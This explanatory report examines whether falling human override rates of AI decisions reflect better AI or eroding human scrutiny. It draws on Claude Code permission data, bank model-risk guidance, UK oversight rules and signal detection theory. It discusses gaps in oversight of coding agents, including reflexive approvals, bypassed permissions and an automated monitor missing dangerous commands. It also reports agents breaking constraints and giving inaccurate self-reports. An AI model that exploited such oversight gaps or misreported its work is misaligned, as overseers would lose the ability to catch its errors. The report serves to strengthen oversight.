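# Comparing human override rates with independently measured AI error rates

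## Why a falling override rate has two explanations

Many organizations let an AI system draft or make decisions and have a person approve or reject them. A bank's model scores a loan application and an underwriter signs it off. A recruitment tool ranks candidates and a hiring manager picks the shortlist. A coding assistant proposes a command and a programmer approves it before it runs. Organizations report that this kind of review is common. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, cites government research on firms that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

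An *override* happens when a human reviewer rejects, reverses or materially changes an AI decision before it takes effect. The *override rate* is the share of human-reviewed AI decisions that reviewers override. It is easy to collect, since software that records approvals can usually log rejections too. Managers are tempted to treat it as a measure of how good the AI is.

The *AI error rate* is the share of those same decisions that were wrong by a standard the organization fixed in advance, whether or not anyone noticed. Measuring it requires *ground truth*, the best available determination of whether a decision was right, made without relying on the AI or the original reviewer. The reviewer's verdict cannot serve as ground truth because reviewers reject some sound decisions and approve some bad ones. One reason they approve bad ones is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's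 output with less checking than it warrants. Light checking of a very reliable system may be a good use of time rather than automation bias.

Suppose reviewers override 80 decisions in every 1,000 one January and 40 in every 1,000 the next. Suppose also that in the first January 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, and that every override was deserved. Perhaps the AI has since improved, so that only 50 are wrong and reviewers still catch four in five. Then 10 bad decisions get through, down from 20. Or perhaps the AI is as fallible as before and reviewers now catch 40 of the 100. Then 60 get through. The override rate is 4% either way. (The full arithmetic linking the two rates also has to allow for mistaken overrides.)

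### Two readings from one company

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published both explanations within six months about the same product, Claude Code. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes code, edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. Before mid-August 2026, it asked permission before acting by default, though users could turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, which the paper described as "a steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops). The paper interprets these findings as a shift from approving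 every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

Anthropic made a different argument in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking through by reflex. The post announced that an automated check would replace most of those prompts by default.

These are different measurements. The override rate excludes sessions on full auto-approval, because they contain no human approvals, while the 97% describes prompts that people faced. Both readings could be right. Still, in each case people were vetting fewer actions or rejecting few of them, and Anthropic interpreted this as trust in February and as habit in August. Both readings also supported the same policy. In February Anthropic argued against requiring humans to approve every action, and in August it made automated checks the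 default on several of its plans.

The company's published figures appear to show a falling override rate, though the comparison may not be reliable. An undated engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue". It discusses older models than the August post, so it was probably published first. If so, rejections fell from 7% to 3%. In the meantime, newer models had arrived and users had had longer to form a habit of approving. Neither post gives the period or the group of users behind its figure, so some of the drop may come from differences in how the rates were measured.

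### The case for earned trust

A better system needs fewer corrections, so an organization that treated every fall in overrides as negligence would penalize the improvement its builders were aiming for. Reviewers also learn. Someone who has watched an assistant handle several hundred similar requests has some idea of where it fails, and can give less attention to routine cases and more to doubtful ones. They may also have learned to give clearer instructions, which lowers the error rate without any change to the model.

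The February study's best support for this reading comes from Anthropic's own staff, for whom it reports both results and interventions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is not ground truth in the sense above. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while Anthropic reports interventions as an average per session.

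The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching, but an interruption is a poor stand-in for a caught error. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The researchers noted that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. They also warned that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test it before release.

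From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest stretches of unsupervised work (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. The researchers reasoned that if better models alone had caused this, the length should have jumped at each release, and they listed growing trust among the likely causes. That inference is fair, but the same smooth growth would be expected if users were relaxing for reasons that had little to do with how often the model was wrong.

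### The case for eroding scrutiny

When an AI is nearly always right, reviewers approve nearly every decision and get used to approving. A bad decision looks much like the many good ones around it, and reviewers often never learn that it was wrong. They remember each error they miss as a correct decision, so errors that should lower their confidence in the AI can raise it.

In support, Anthropic reported that users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans when Claude proposes an approach and waits for agreement, so they are evidently capable of refusing. Anthropic also measured how often people avoid being asked. It found that 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

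This evidence does not settle which explanation is correct. The post acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of them were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97%. The comparison with plans is inconclusive too, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and people can reject a plan as a matter of taste. Stronger evidence for the August reading comes from a separate test, in which the company showed a plainly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers and only 13.6% of them refused it. The experimenters knew the right answer beforehand, so they did not have to infer it from what people clicked. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the company, accepted the diagnosis ("Confirmation fatigue is real") but pointed out that the automated replacement still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

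Both explanations can be true in the same office in the same month, because checking starts to feel pointless as the AI improves. When both are true, the practical question is how much of the fall is due to each.

### What bank supervisors asked for in 2011

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades, because loan officers have long been able to set aside a credit score. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 with technical changes. The passage on overrides, reproduced in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), covers cases where users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output based on their expert judgment. Banks were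 to document these cases, evaluate the reasons for them, and "track and analyze override performance".

The important measure is override performance, meaning how the overridden cases turned out. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, gives a rule of thumb: when underwriters approve applicants who score below the cutoff, those accounts should perform no worse than the accounts just above it. If they perform worse, the underwriters' judgment is costing the bank money, however carefully they exercised it.

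The 2011 text also required outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank that followed it would therefore have had a record of overrides and an independent record of the model's errors. The passage on overrides warns that a high rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision, but it gives no such warning about a low rate. Elsewhere the FDIC text does say that users may be weak critics, since they are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage and may wrongly infer from favorable outcomes that a model carries little risk.

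On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring but does not mention overrides. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that act on their own through tools) because they consider both new and changing quickly. They leave banks to work out suitable controls for these systems from their own risk management practices. The guidance is unenforceable by its own terms, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

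Under the new guidance, supervisors therefore still encourage a bank with a conventional credit model to measure the model's errors, but no longer explicitly prompt it to study what its staff do about them. The guidance includes neither for a bank whose loan officers approve recommendations from a language model. That may change. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, the regulator said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Some supervisors elsewhere do ask for override counts. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, wants validators of credit-rating models to estimate how often staff override a rating and by how many notches.

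### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under British law, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and the organization must then provide extra safeguards. ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what makes involvement meaningful (ADM is automated decision-making). The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision about a person. The organization should keep a record of how the human was involved.

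The chapter does not require organizations to provide an override rate or evidence that overrides were right. Its criteria concern the reviewer's position and conduct, and a trained, authorized reviewer who opens every file and approves every recommendation could leave a record that appears to satisfy them. The ICO also rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute for involvement, because some decisions would then receive no check. But nothing in the chapter prevents an organization from re-examining a sample of decisions to measure errors and find out how well the reviewer is doing.

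ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers told the regulator's staff that their hiring tools only supported human decisions. In one case study, the tool graded candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all of them, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. An override rate taken across all the candidates would combine real scrutiny of the greens with almost no scrutiny of the reds, who would be the most exposed to uncorrected errors.

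The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding test in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under this test, oversight is "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. An organization cannot show either without some independent evidence of which decisions were wrong.

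A brochure from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial center, recommends monitoring how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it. This would flag both the manager who glances at the reds and a careful reviewer whose AI system had become very good. To tell them apart, someone has to check how many of the decisions they approved were wrong.

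## The arithmetic that links overrides to errors

Reviewers override some AI decisions because the AI is wrong and others because they are wrong themselves, and an override rate counts both. The example of the two Januaries assumed that reviewers rejected only bad decisions. Without that assumption, a third possible explanation for a falling override rate is that reviewers have stopped rejecting good decisions.

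### Deriving the formula

E is the AI error rate and O is the override rate, both over the same set of reviewed decisions. The *catch rate*, C, is the share of wrong AI decisions that reviewers override. The *mistaken-override rate*, M, is the share of correct AI decisions that they override. These two rates have different denominators, so when 95% of AI decisions are correct, a small M can produce more overrides than a large C.

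Wrong decisions are a share E of the total and reviewers override a share C of them, so caught errors amount to E × C of all decisions. Correct decisions are the remaining 1 − E, and reviewers override a share M of those, which adds (1 − E) × M. Every AI decision is either right or wrong by the standard the organization fixed in advance, so these two groups account for every override:

O = E × C + (1 − E) × M

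Reviewers approve the rest of the wrong decisions. Their share of all decisions is the *missed-error rate*:

Missed errors = E × (1 − C)

The *gap* is the AI error rate minus the override rate. Substituting the expression for O gives E − E × C − (1 − E) × M, and collecting the first two terms leaves:

E − O = E × (1 − C) − (1 − E) × M

The gap is therefore missed errors minus mistaken overrides. If it is positive, reviewers wrongly approve more decisions than they wrongly reject. If it is zero, the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent, but both may be common.

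Rearranging the formula for O also shows how closely overrides should follow errors:

O = M + E × (C − M)

If E falls by one point and reviewers behave as before, O falls by C − M points. Reviewers who cannot tell good decisions from bad ones override both at the same rate, so C equals M and the override rate stays the same however much the AI improves or gets worse.

### Three ways to reach 4.56%

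Suppose the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong (E), and reviewers catch 60% of those errors (C) but also override 4% of the correct decisions (M). Caught errors are 0.05 × 0.60, or 3% of all decisions, and mistaken overrides are 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. The override rate is therefore 6.8%, and reviewers miss errors in 2% of decisions. If the override rate is 4.56% a year later, a change in E, C or M alone could have produced the whole drop.

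| | E | C | M | Override rate | Missed errors | Mistaken overrides | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 4% | 6.8% | 2% | 3.8% | −1.8 |
| The AI improves | 1% | 60% | 4% | 4.56% | 0.4% | 3.96% | −3.56 |
| Scrutiny erodes | 5% | 15.2% | 4% | 4.56% | 4.24% | 3.8% | +0.44 |
| Reviewers stop rejecting good work | 5% | 60% | 1.64% | 4.56% | 2% | 1.56% | +0.44 |

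An independent measure of the error rate identifies the case where the AI has improved, because E has dropped from 5% to 1%. It does not distinguish eroded scrutiny from reviewers who have stopped rejecting good work. In both of those cases the error rate is 5%, the override rate is 4.56% and the gap has widened from −1.8 points to +0.44, so a widening gap alone does not prove that scrutiny is eroding. The number of missed errors has more than doubled under eroded scrutiny, but it is unchanged when reviewers have only become more accurate about good work.

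*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same arithmetic to decisions with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan, and extends it to the accuracy of the final decisions. With only two answers, overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong, so the final error rate is missed errors plus mistaken overrides. The gap between the AI's error rate and the override rate is the difference between those two quantities, so it can stay the same while the final error rate changes a great deal. With the table's figures, 8.04% of final decisions are wrong if scrutiny has eroded, and 3.56% if reviewers have stopped rejecting good work.

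At the starting point, the final error rate is 5.8%, which is worse than the 5% the AI would have managed alone. In every 10,000 decisions, the reviewers catch 300 errors but overturn 380 correct decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, the final decisions must be less accurate than the AI's own. The improved AI in the table easily meets this condition, with overrides at 4.56% and errors at 1%. An organization may still have reason to keep its reviewers, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Rejecting a harmless command from a coding assistant wastes a minute, while approving a destructive one can lose a week's work.

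### What the two rates leave open

Measuring E and O leaves one equation with two unknowns, C and M. Suppose the error rate is 5% and the override rate is 4.56%. If reviewers never reject a correct decision, they catch 91.2% of the AI's errors (C). If every override is a mistake, they catch none and reject 4.8% of the AI's correct decisions (M). Every combination of C and M on the line between these extremes fits the same two measurements.

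The measurements put limits on missed errors. Reviewers cannot miss more errors than the AI makes, so E is the upper limit. They also cannot catch more errors than the number of decisions they override, so if E is higher than the override rate, the gap between them is the lower limit. With these figures, between 0.44% and 5% of all decisions are errors that reviewers approved. That range is too wide to use for managing a review team, but the upper limit is useful when the AI has improved. Once E is down to 1%, missed errors cannot exceed 1% of decisions, even if reviewers approve everything without reading it.

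Both a perfect reviewer and a poor one can produce a gap of zero between the override rate and the error rate. Suppose the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches only 20% of those errors and overrides about 4.2% of the correct decisions still has an override rate of 5%, because caught errors make up 1% of all decisions and mistaken overrides make up 4%. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the point with ten decisions, three of which the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who overrides three decisions could correct all three errors, leaving all ten decisions correct, or could override three that were already correct, leaving only four correct.

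Experiments have produced a near-match of this kind. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so E was 23%. In 21% of cases the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

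These figures fit the formula if keeping one's own answer when the AI disagrees counts as an override, and if people keep any answer the AI agrees with, as the researchers' model assumes. People overrode about 24% of the AI's answers, almost the same as its 23% error rate. But they caught only about 45% of its errors, partly because people and the AI were often wrong in the same cases, and more than half of their overrides were of correct answers. The averages cover very different tasks, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a manager who saw only the override and error rates might reasonably have thought the reviewers were doing well.

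For decisions with two possible answers, also measuring the accuracy of the final decisions removes the ambiguity. Schoeffer and colleagues built a tool that uses this figure, the AI's accuracy and the share of its recommendations that people followed to calculate how often people follow or override right and wrong recommendations. The share of decisions in which reviewers catch an error is half the sum of the override rate and the improvement in accuracy over the AI alone. If the AI's error rate (E) is 5%, the override rate (O) is 4.56% and the final error rate is 8.04%, accuracy has fallen by 3.04 points. Reviewers therefore catch errors in 0.76% of decisions, which is 15.2% of the AI's errors (C). This formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. The more general solution is to estimate C and M separately by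 re-examining samples of both approved and overridden decisions.

### Seeing an error and being willing to reject it

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study people who watch for faint signals. An observer scores a *hit* by reporting a signal that is there and a *false alarm* by reporting one that is not. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI, with the AI's errors as the signal, which makes C the hit rate and M the false-alarm rate. They count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, so an organization must choose a standard of fairness before it can count errors.

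The theory separates two things that a catch rate combines. *Sensitivity* is how well reviewers can distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily they reject a decision, given how suspicious it looks. In this model, each decision arouses some suspicion, with wrong decisions arousing more on average, and the reviewer overrides any decision that passes a threshold. If errors become harder to spot and the threshold stays the same, C falls but M does not, whereas raising the threshold lowers both.

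The usual measures are

d′ = z(C) − z(M)

c = −½ × [z(C) + z(M)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity, and a higher c means more reluctance to reject. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong decisions.

At the starting point in the table d′ is 2.0. Where scrutiny erodes it drops to 0.7, so the reviewers have become much worse at distinguishing errors from sound work. Where they stop rejecting good work it rises to 2.4. (The value of c rises in both, because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when d′ does. It is safer to read c alongside C and M than by itself.)

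A change in willingness alone can also produce an override rate of 4.56%. If reviewers detect errors as well as before (d′ stays at 2.0) but become more reluctant to reject, this happens when C is about 49.5% and M about 2.2%. Missed errors rise from 2% to roughly 2.5%, and the gap is again +0.44 points. Training these reviewers to spot errors would probably help less than asking why they hesitate. The reason might be pressure to clear a queue or a form that makes rejecting tedious.

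### When the threshold moves

Thresholds can move without any change in the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. People who saw the sources agree nevertheless followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. E therefore stayed at 25% while C and M both fell.

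The threshold can also move towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had language models check work and varied how much of the procedure behind it they saw. It reports that longer records left error detection essentially unchanged but led the models to reject an extra 21 percentage points of correct work. At an error rate of 5%, that would add about 20 points to the override rate with almost no change in the errors caught. The models were always shown the evidence of each planted error, so the result may not hold for errors that are harder to find.

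In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave most of them one of several kinds of AI help. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence before declaring a theme present, but overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, so an accuracy score would have hidden this shift. Participants with more knowledge of the task were better at telling present themes from absent ones, but their evidence thresholds were no different from those of other participants. Participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, so the study measured how they judged the task, not their willingness to override the AI. It does give a reason to doubt that experienced reviewers are immune to such shifts.

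Signal detection papers differ in what they count as a hit, so a reader comparing them can easily get the direction of a bias wrong. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, so their hit rate corresponds to 1 − M and their false-alarm rate to 1 − C. Sensitivity is the same under either labeling, but the sign of c reverses, so a positive c in their paper means a tendency to reject the AI's advice.

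A higher threshold for overriding may be justified. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is, and people working with an automated system should take its expected error rates into account. If overriding a correct decision is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer of an AI with a 5% error rate should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one, because correct decisions are 19 times as common. At a 1% error rate, the figure is 99.

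The starting reviewers in the table override at a ratio of about 4.5, which would be right if a missed error did roughly four times as much harm as a mistaken override. If those harms stayed the same and the AI's error rate fell to 1%, reviewers who were equally good at telling errors from correct decisions and adjusted perfectly would let their catch rate fall from 60% to about 28%. They would override about 0.8% of decisions and miss errors in about 0.7%, compared with 2% before the AI improved. An auditor who looked only at C would see it roughly halve and might conclude that the reviewers had stopped checking. A better AI does not explain the eroded scrutiny in the table, because the AI's error rate there did not change.

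### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice call the combination of high C and low M *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a more demanding goal than detecting errors, since overseers must also avoid adding mistakes of their own. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also overrides all the correct advice. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design job tests in which candidates may use AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they likewise use signal detection theory to model tasks in which candidates check the AI's work.

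The best-known pair of measures comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), in which each person answers without help, then sees the AI's answer and decides again. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's answer when the AI is correct. Self-reliance resembles C, and one minus AI reliance resembles M, but both measures cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so they show whether the advice changed the person's mind. Without a first answer, researchers can't distinguish a reviewer whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

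Their experiment produced something close to the table's benign scenario. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI's judgment. Relative AI reliance was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed, at 72% without them and 69% with them. People shown the explanations rejected good advice less often and bad advice about as often, so their override rate would have been lower for a harmless reason. The experimenters had picked cases so that the AI was wrong half the time, which makes the absolute levels a poor guide to ordinary work.

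Few approval systems ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's, because this takes up much of the time the AI is meant to save. Schoeffer and colleagues also worry that people may anchor on their own first guess, and they developed their measures for the more common case where the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation from the start. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the competing measures, found little research on how valid they are across fields. An organization that compares its own figures with published ones should first check which cases each study counted.

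*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the loss from poor reliance in the same units as the payoff from the decisions. It compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with one who must also accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the real people did but can choose when. The difference in payoff between the two ideals is *reliance loss*, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the constrained ideal and the real people is *discrimination loss*, the payoff lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

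When the researchers applied this to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this accounted for very little of their loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss. Overriding more often would have brought their override rate closer to the ideal but gained them almost nothing, unless they had also become better at choosing which answers to reject.

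## Counting overrides so that the rate means something

The formulas above treat the override rate as known, but it depends on what counts as an override. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. If corrections, rejections and reports of failure also count, users objected after 50% of their prompts. An analyst could defend either figure as the override rate.

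### The unit

An organization can count overrides per action, per plan, per case or per session. In the SWE-chat data, a session averages about 13 prompts, and each prompt leads to about nine actions, such as running a command or editing a file. If those averages hold for the Claude Code sessions, objecting after half of all prompts means about six objections per session, which is a rate of 50% per prompt but about 6% per action.

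Anthropic contrasted the 3% of permission requests that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. But a plan can contain many steps, so users could be equally critical of plans and permission requests and still produce both figures. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, users object to each step 3% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject the plan. They would then reject 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, of plans. This is only an illustration, because real plans vary in length and people also object to the general approach.

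Companies sometimes change the unit in the middle of a comparison. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its automated review mode include at least one interruption to the user, and compares this with customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. A chat can contain many actions, and an action can be blocked without interrupting the user, so the two percentages measure different things.

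The AI can also change what counts as one decision. According to Anthropic, the automated check in Claude Code treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If an agent in a system that counts this way starts joining its commands, it presents users with fewer, larger decisions, and the rejection rate may rise even though users object to the same things as before.

A sensible unit for counting overrides is the smallest one that a reviewer decides on separately and that someone else could later judge right or wrong. For a lender, that would usually be the loan application. The error rate has to use the same unit, because the difference between errors per step and overrides per plan is meaningless.

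### What counts as an override

Outright rejections are easy to classify, but edits, interruptions, requests to redo the work and later reversals need written rules. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, gives one workable set. It counts a message as pushback if the person corrects the agent, refuses or reverts its work, stops it early, or changes direction because of what it did. Answering the agent's question or adding information it could not have had does not count. A question counts as a correction if it casts doubt on the agent's choice, but not if it asks for an explanation. Two people applying that last rule will sometimes disagree, so it is worth having both label the same sample and comparing the results.

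An edit should count as an override only if it is material, and the organization has to define "material" before it starts counting. For example, changing the amount of a loan is material, but fixing a spelling mistake in the letter is not. The organization also has to record the reason for each interruption, since users often stop an agent for reasons other than an error.

Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits (the versions they saved to the project's history). Users deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote most of the rest themselves. Someone who approves an edit and deletes it an hour later, before committing it, has overruled the AI, but the permission log still shows an approval. If a change takes effect when the user commits it, the deletion is an override. If it takes effect when the file changes, the deletion is a later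 reversal and belongs with the evidence on outcomes. Either rule works if the organization applies it consistently. A deletion doesn't always mean the AI made an error, since people also discard code they no longer need.

Even a careful count of reversals doesn't show why users kept or reversed the output. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when the agent wrote virtually everything they committed, and 56% when they wrote some of the committed code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny. Their security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code that agents wrote almost alone. That makes better output a less convincing explanation, although the two groups of projects may differ in other ways.

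A definition can also make overrides look like a measure of errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from two datasets, one of them SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, or about 0.8 per session. It reports that the overall rate fell over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes. But it counted an episode only if a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, so the fall, like a fall in an override rate, could mean that the agents made fewer errors or that developers objected to fewer of them.

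### The denominator

The override rate covers only decisions that a person reviewed, and in Claude Code many actions ran without review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The quarter of interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off also add no reviewed decisions, and some tools, such as those that read and search files, never need approval.

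Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 700 run under standing rules. The user reviews the other 300 and rejects nine. The override rate is 3%, but the user has rejected 0.9% of all actions. If the user then writes a rule for 100 commands they always approved, the override rate rises to 4.5%, with the same nine rejections. If the new rule instead covers the commands they used to reject, the rate drops to zero. An organization should therefore report *coverage*, the share of AI decisions that a person reviewed, next to the override rate.

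Coverage also tends to vary with difficulty. Anthropic had Claude classify actions taken through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. Some human involvement appeared to be present in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. If reviewers see more of the simple work, an override rate computed from what they see is a poor guide to the difficult work.

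A product change can make earlier and later override rates incomparable. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Manual approval returns if that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The decisions left for people are then mostly disputed ones, so a rise in the rejection rate from 3% to 30% would not show that users had become ten times as vigilant.

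Errors among unreviewed decisions are worth measuring too, but separately, because no reviewer had a chance to catch them.

### How the rate can fall while judgment stays the same

The simplest reason for an override rate to fall is an influx of easy cases. Suppose reviewers override 8% of 1,000 complicated insurance claims, and the insurer then adds 1,000 simple claims, of which they override 1%. The combined rate is 4.5%. The AI's error rate probably falls too, so a manager might conclude that the AI has improved, even though it handles each type of claim exactly as before. Reporting the override and error rates separately for each type of case prevents this mistake.

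Splitting decisions has a similar effect. If reviewers reject 20 of 100 ten-step plans, each because of one bad step, having them review each step separately produces 20 rejections in 1,000 decisions, so the override rate falls from 20% to 2%. Reviewers may also catch fewer bad steps, because a step can look harmless without the rest of the plan.

Some corrections happen before a reviewer sees the output. A reviewer who keeps rejecting the same kind of command may add a standing instruction telling the agent not to use it. Software can also correct the agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a second AI agent that detects when a coding agent drifts from the user's instructions and redirects it. In a randomized comparison on live traffic, engineers with this system intervened significantly less often per session. This drop is not evidence that the engineers lowered their standards or that the coding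 agent needed less correction. An organization with such a system has to decide whether to grade the AI's output before or after the automatic correction. The version the reviewer saw is the right one to compare with human overrides.

Finally, reviewers who used to reject bad drafts may find it quicker to fix and approve them. If the software logs these edited drafts as approvals, and half of all rejections become edits, an override rate of 8% falls to 4% even though reviewers object to just as many drafts.

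### What to log

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The AI's output as the reviewer saw it | Judging the decision again later |
| The final decision, with any edits | Finding overrides that the software logged as approvals |
| Model version and standing instructions | Dating changes in the AI |
| Type of case and level of risk | Separating a change in the mix from a change in judgment |
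| Who or what approved the decision | Excluding automatic approvals |
| The reviewer, and how many decisions they had already made that session | Comparing reviewers and checking for fatigue |
| When the reviewer opened the case and when they decided | Finding approvals too fast to have involved reading |
| Reason for the override | Separating errors from preferences and changed requirements |

The number of decisions a person has already made is easy to leave out, but it can greatly affect the override rate. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

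Existing software provides some of these records. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, can export every permission decision along with its source. According to Anthropic's documentation, the source may be a configuration setting, an automated script or one of several kinds of user choice, so an analyst who counted every "accept" as a human approval would understate the override rate. The record has no field for the reason behind a rejection, and the analyst has to match it to a separate record to find the model's name. Cowork also truncates long inputs, so a later reviewer may not see everything the first one approved.

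Privacy settings can cause the same problem. By default, Claude Code removes the text of prompts and the details of commands from the detailed traces it exports. An organization that keeps this setting may know that an employee approved a command but not which one, so nobody can re-examine the decision. The organization could store the full content for a random sample of decisions under restricted access.

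*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which proposes controls for robots and other physical systems, describes a fuller log. The log records what the agent proposed, what the system allowed, why a person intervened and how things turned out. The paper also distinguishes five kinds of human authority, from approving each action beforehand to inspecting it afterwards. If the log also recorded which kind applied, the override rate could exclude actions that a supervisor could only inspect afterwards.

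### Time, comments and other signs of scrutiny

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often people reject outputs, why they reject them, and how long they spend on reviews. It also recommends reading individual cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good.

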